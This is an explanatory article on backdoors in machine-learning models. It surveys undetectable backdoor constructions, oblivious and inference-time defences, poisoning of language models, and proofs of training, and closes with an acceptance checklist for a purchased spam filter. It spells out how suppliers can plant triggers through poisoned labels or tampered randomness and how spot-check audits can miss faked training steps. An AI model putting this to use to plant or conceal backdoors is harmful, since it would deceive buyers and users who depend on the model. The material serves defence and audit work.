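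*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the supplier's, so the key gives little advantage. The paper's own construction works for deep networks, and nobody can reliably detect it, even with unlimited computing power. But it needs a fixed random first layer, and later layers whose outputs change roughly in proportion to changes in their inputs. It also gives the supplier a different power, the ability to find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Eggen and colleagues' attack works on the kinds of image classifier used in practice, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

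### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a buyer might get rid of an undetectable backdoor. The buyer works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, and never relies on its response to the suspicious input itself. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

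Suppose a lender buys a model that estimates how much each applicant can repay, and the true amount is close to a weighted sum of the applicant's features. To assess one applicant, the lender picks two random points on a straight line through the applicant's features, at distances of 4 and 8 in the same direction. If the model gives \$1,000 for the first and \$1,400 for the second, the amount rises by \$100 per unit of distance, so the lender estimates \$600 for the applicant. The lender repeats this with other random points and takes the median estimate.

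A backdoor can change the model's answer for this applicant to anything, but the lender never asks for that answer. If the model is badly wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, at most 2% of the pairs contain a bad answer, which is too few to distort the median. The lender can check the model's average accuracy with a private test, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier. But the lender must draw each point so that the point, on its own, looks like a random applicant. Choosing points evenly along the line would not achieve this.

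The method also magnifies small errors. If each of the two answers may be off by \$10, the result may be off by \$30. The possible error grows in proportion to the number of features, though Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this growth when the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise.

All of this depends on what the lender knows about the true answers. The 2024 paper gives methods for amounts that are close to a weighted sum or a polynomial, and for yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. These methods assume random inputs of a known kind. Nobody has shown that a rule for recognising spam or cats has such a simple form, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the idea could help with real models.

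Randomized smoothing also takes a vote over many inputs, but it uses inputs close to the suspicious one. A supplier can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the average accuracy. The 2022 paper proposed smoothing as a partial remedy, provided the buyer knows how large a change the trigger makes. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can choose a larger trigger.

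### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A buyer may find it easier to judge one incoming message than to search the whole model for a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes judging a single input as a game. The attacker chooses an honest classifier and a distribution of inputs, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must change the classifier's decision on the trigger while changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all decisions. The defender receives either the honest classifier with an ordinary input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

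The defender can use the delivered classifier to label ordinary inputs, train new classifiers on small samples of them, and reject a suspicious input if the new classifiers' majority vote disagrees with the delivered classifier. For example, suppose the VC dimension $d$ is 100 and the attacker has altered one decision in 100,000. With samples of 10,000 inputs each, classifiers trained with the right learning method err on at most about 1% of ordinary inputs, and at most about 10% of the samples contain an altered decision. A majority vote can overcome both the classifiers' ordinary errors and the effect of the altered samples.

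Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of failure is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to the 50% that guessing would give. For a linear filter over 50,000 words, $d\varepsilon$ is about 0.05 if the attacker altered one decision in a million. With limited computing power, defence is still possible for any class of rules that can be learned efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible for the class of all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a program so that nobody can see what was changed. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

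These results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender might be unable to tell which of two classifiers had been altered. A real spammer does choose the trigger, and the footer never occurs in ordinary mail, so the theorem doesn't protect the company against this attack.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* gives another reply for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger's rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both learned a simple secret rule, and neither could learn one based on a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of messages with the trigger, which a company that has just bought a filter won't have. The paper's theorem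 also doesn't cover suppliers who manipulate random numbers or edit the weights.

### Proving that a declared training run took place

The company could ask the supplier to prove how it trained the filter. If the supplier hands over the data and the program, the simplest check is to run the training again. For a linear filter this takes little time, and the weights should match except for tiny rounding differences.

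Repeating all of a large network's training may take as much computation as the original run. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that needs less, called proof of learning. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. An auditor then repeats a few of these stretches and compares the results with the saved weights. Rounding differs between machines, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest supplier may be able to exploit.

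An auditor who checks only some stretches of a training run can miss the ones the supplier faked. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the supplier faked ten, an auditor who repeats 50 has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. If the supplier faked only one, the chance is 5%.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud suggested ways to check that the saved weights fit the declared data. A network usually does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it hasn't seen, so the auditor can test for this advantage at each saved point. This can reveal declared examples that the supplier left out of training. It is much less useful for finding a few secretly added examples, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test.

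Both checks require the auditor to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this. It proves that the training program produced the weights, but reveals neither the data nor the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the supplier first commits to its data and weights, so that it can't change them later, and then proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the committed data. For example, if the company already suspects a particular footer, it might ask how many messages labelled "legitimate" contain it.

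Proving how a neural network was trained still takes a great deal of computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They call a proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Early systems could handle logistic regression, so a small email filter is a more realistic candidate.

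Proving less makes larger models possible, as the table shows.

| What the proof covers | Largest case reported | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of training | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Training of small added parts of a language model | Size not comparable | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| A finished model's score on chosen test data | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

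The second row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). At its speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours, and a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.18 seconds. But a proof of fine-tuning doesn't show how the original model was trained. The last row is Liang and colleagues' own method, which they timed one operation at a time, so a complete proof would take longer. The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the supplier can't tune the model to the test. As with any private test, though, the score may not reveal a backdoor.

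Proofs of training also have to cover the random numbers. In the second construction from 2022, the supplier runs the declared program on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a check of the program and data would pass. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together.

Even a complete proof shows only that the declared program and data produced the weights. If the supplier's 100,000 messages include 500 spam messages that contain the footer and are labeled "legitimate", the proof will be valid and the filter will have a backdoor. The company still has to audit the labels and find out where the messages came from. The proof makes that work worthwhile because it shows that the filter learned from these messages. It can also support a certificate against poisoning by showing that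 the supplier trained separate classifiers on separate parts of the data, which the certificate requires.

### An acceptance record for the email filter

If the supplier lets the company see the training messages and repeat the training, the company can write down each claim it wants to rely on, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which that evidence holds. The figures below continue the earlier examples.

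| Claim | Evidence | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The declared data and program produced the filter | The company repeated the training and got the same weights | Doesn't show that the data is honest |
| Fewer than 300 of the 100,000 labels are false | 1,000 random checks found no false label | 95% confidence; doesn't cover clean-label poisoning |
| No word absent from the company's mail affects a decision | The company set the weights of those words to zero | Triggers made of ordinary words remain possible |
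| The true error is below 2.4% | 100 mistakes on 10,000 private messages, after the weights were changed | 95% confidence; ordinary mail only |
| Five added words can't hide spam with a score above 3.1 | The five lowest weights add up to −3.1 | Doesn't cover longer additions or deleted words |
| The filter in use is the one tested | Its hash matches the one recorded at the test | The company must protect the recorded hash |
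| Up to 300 false labels can't change a decision | None | The supplier trained only one filter, without a certificate |

The company can ask the supplier for a partitioned version to fill the last gap, or accept the risk and have staff review some of the mail that the filter passes. Each update from the supplier changes the hash, so the company has to repeat the tests.
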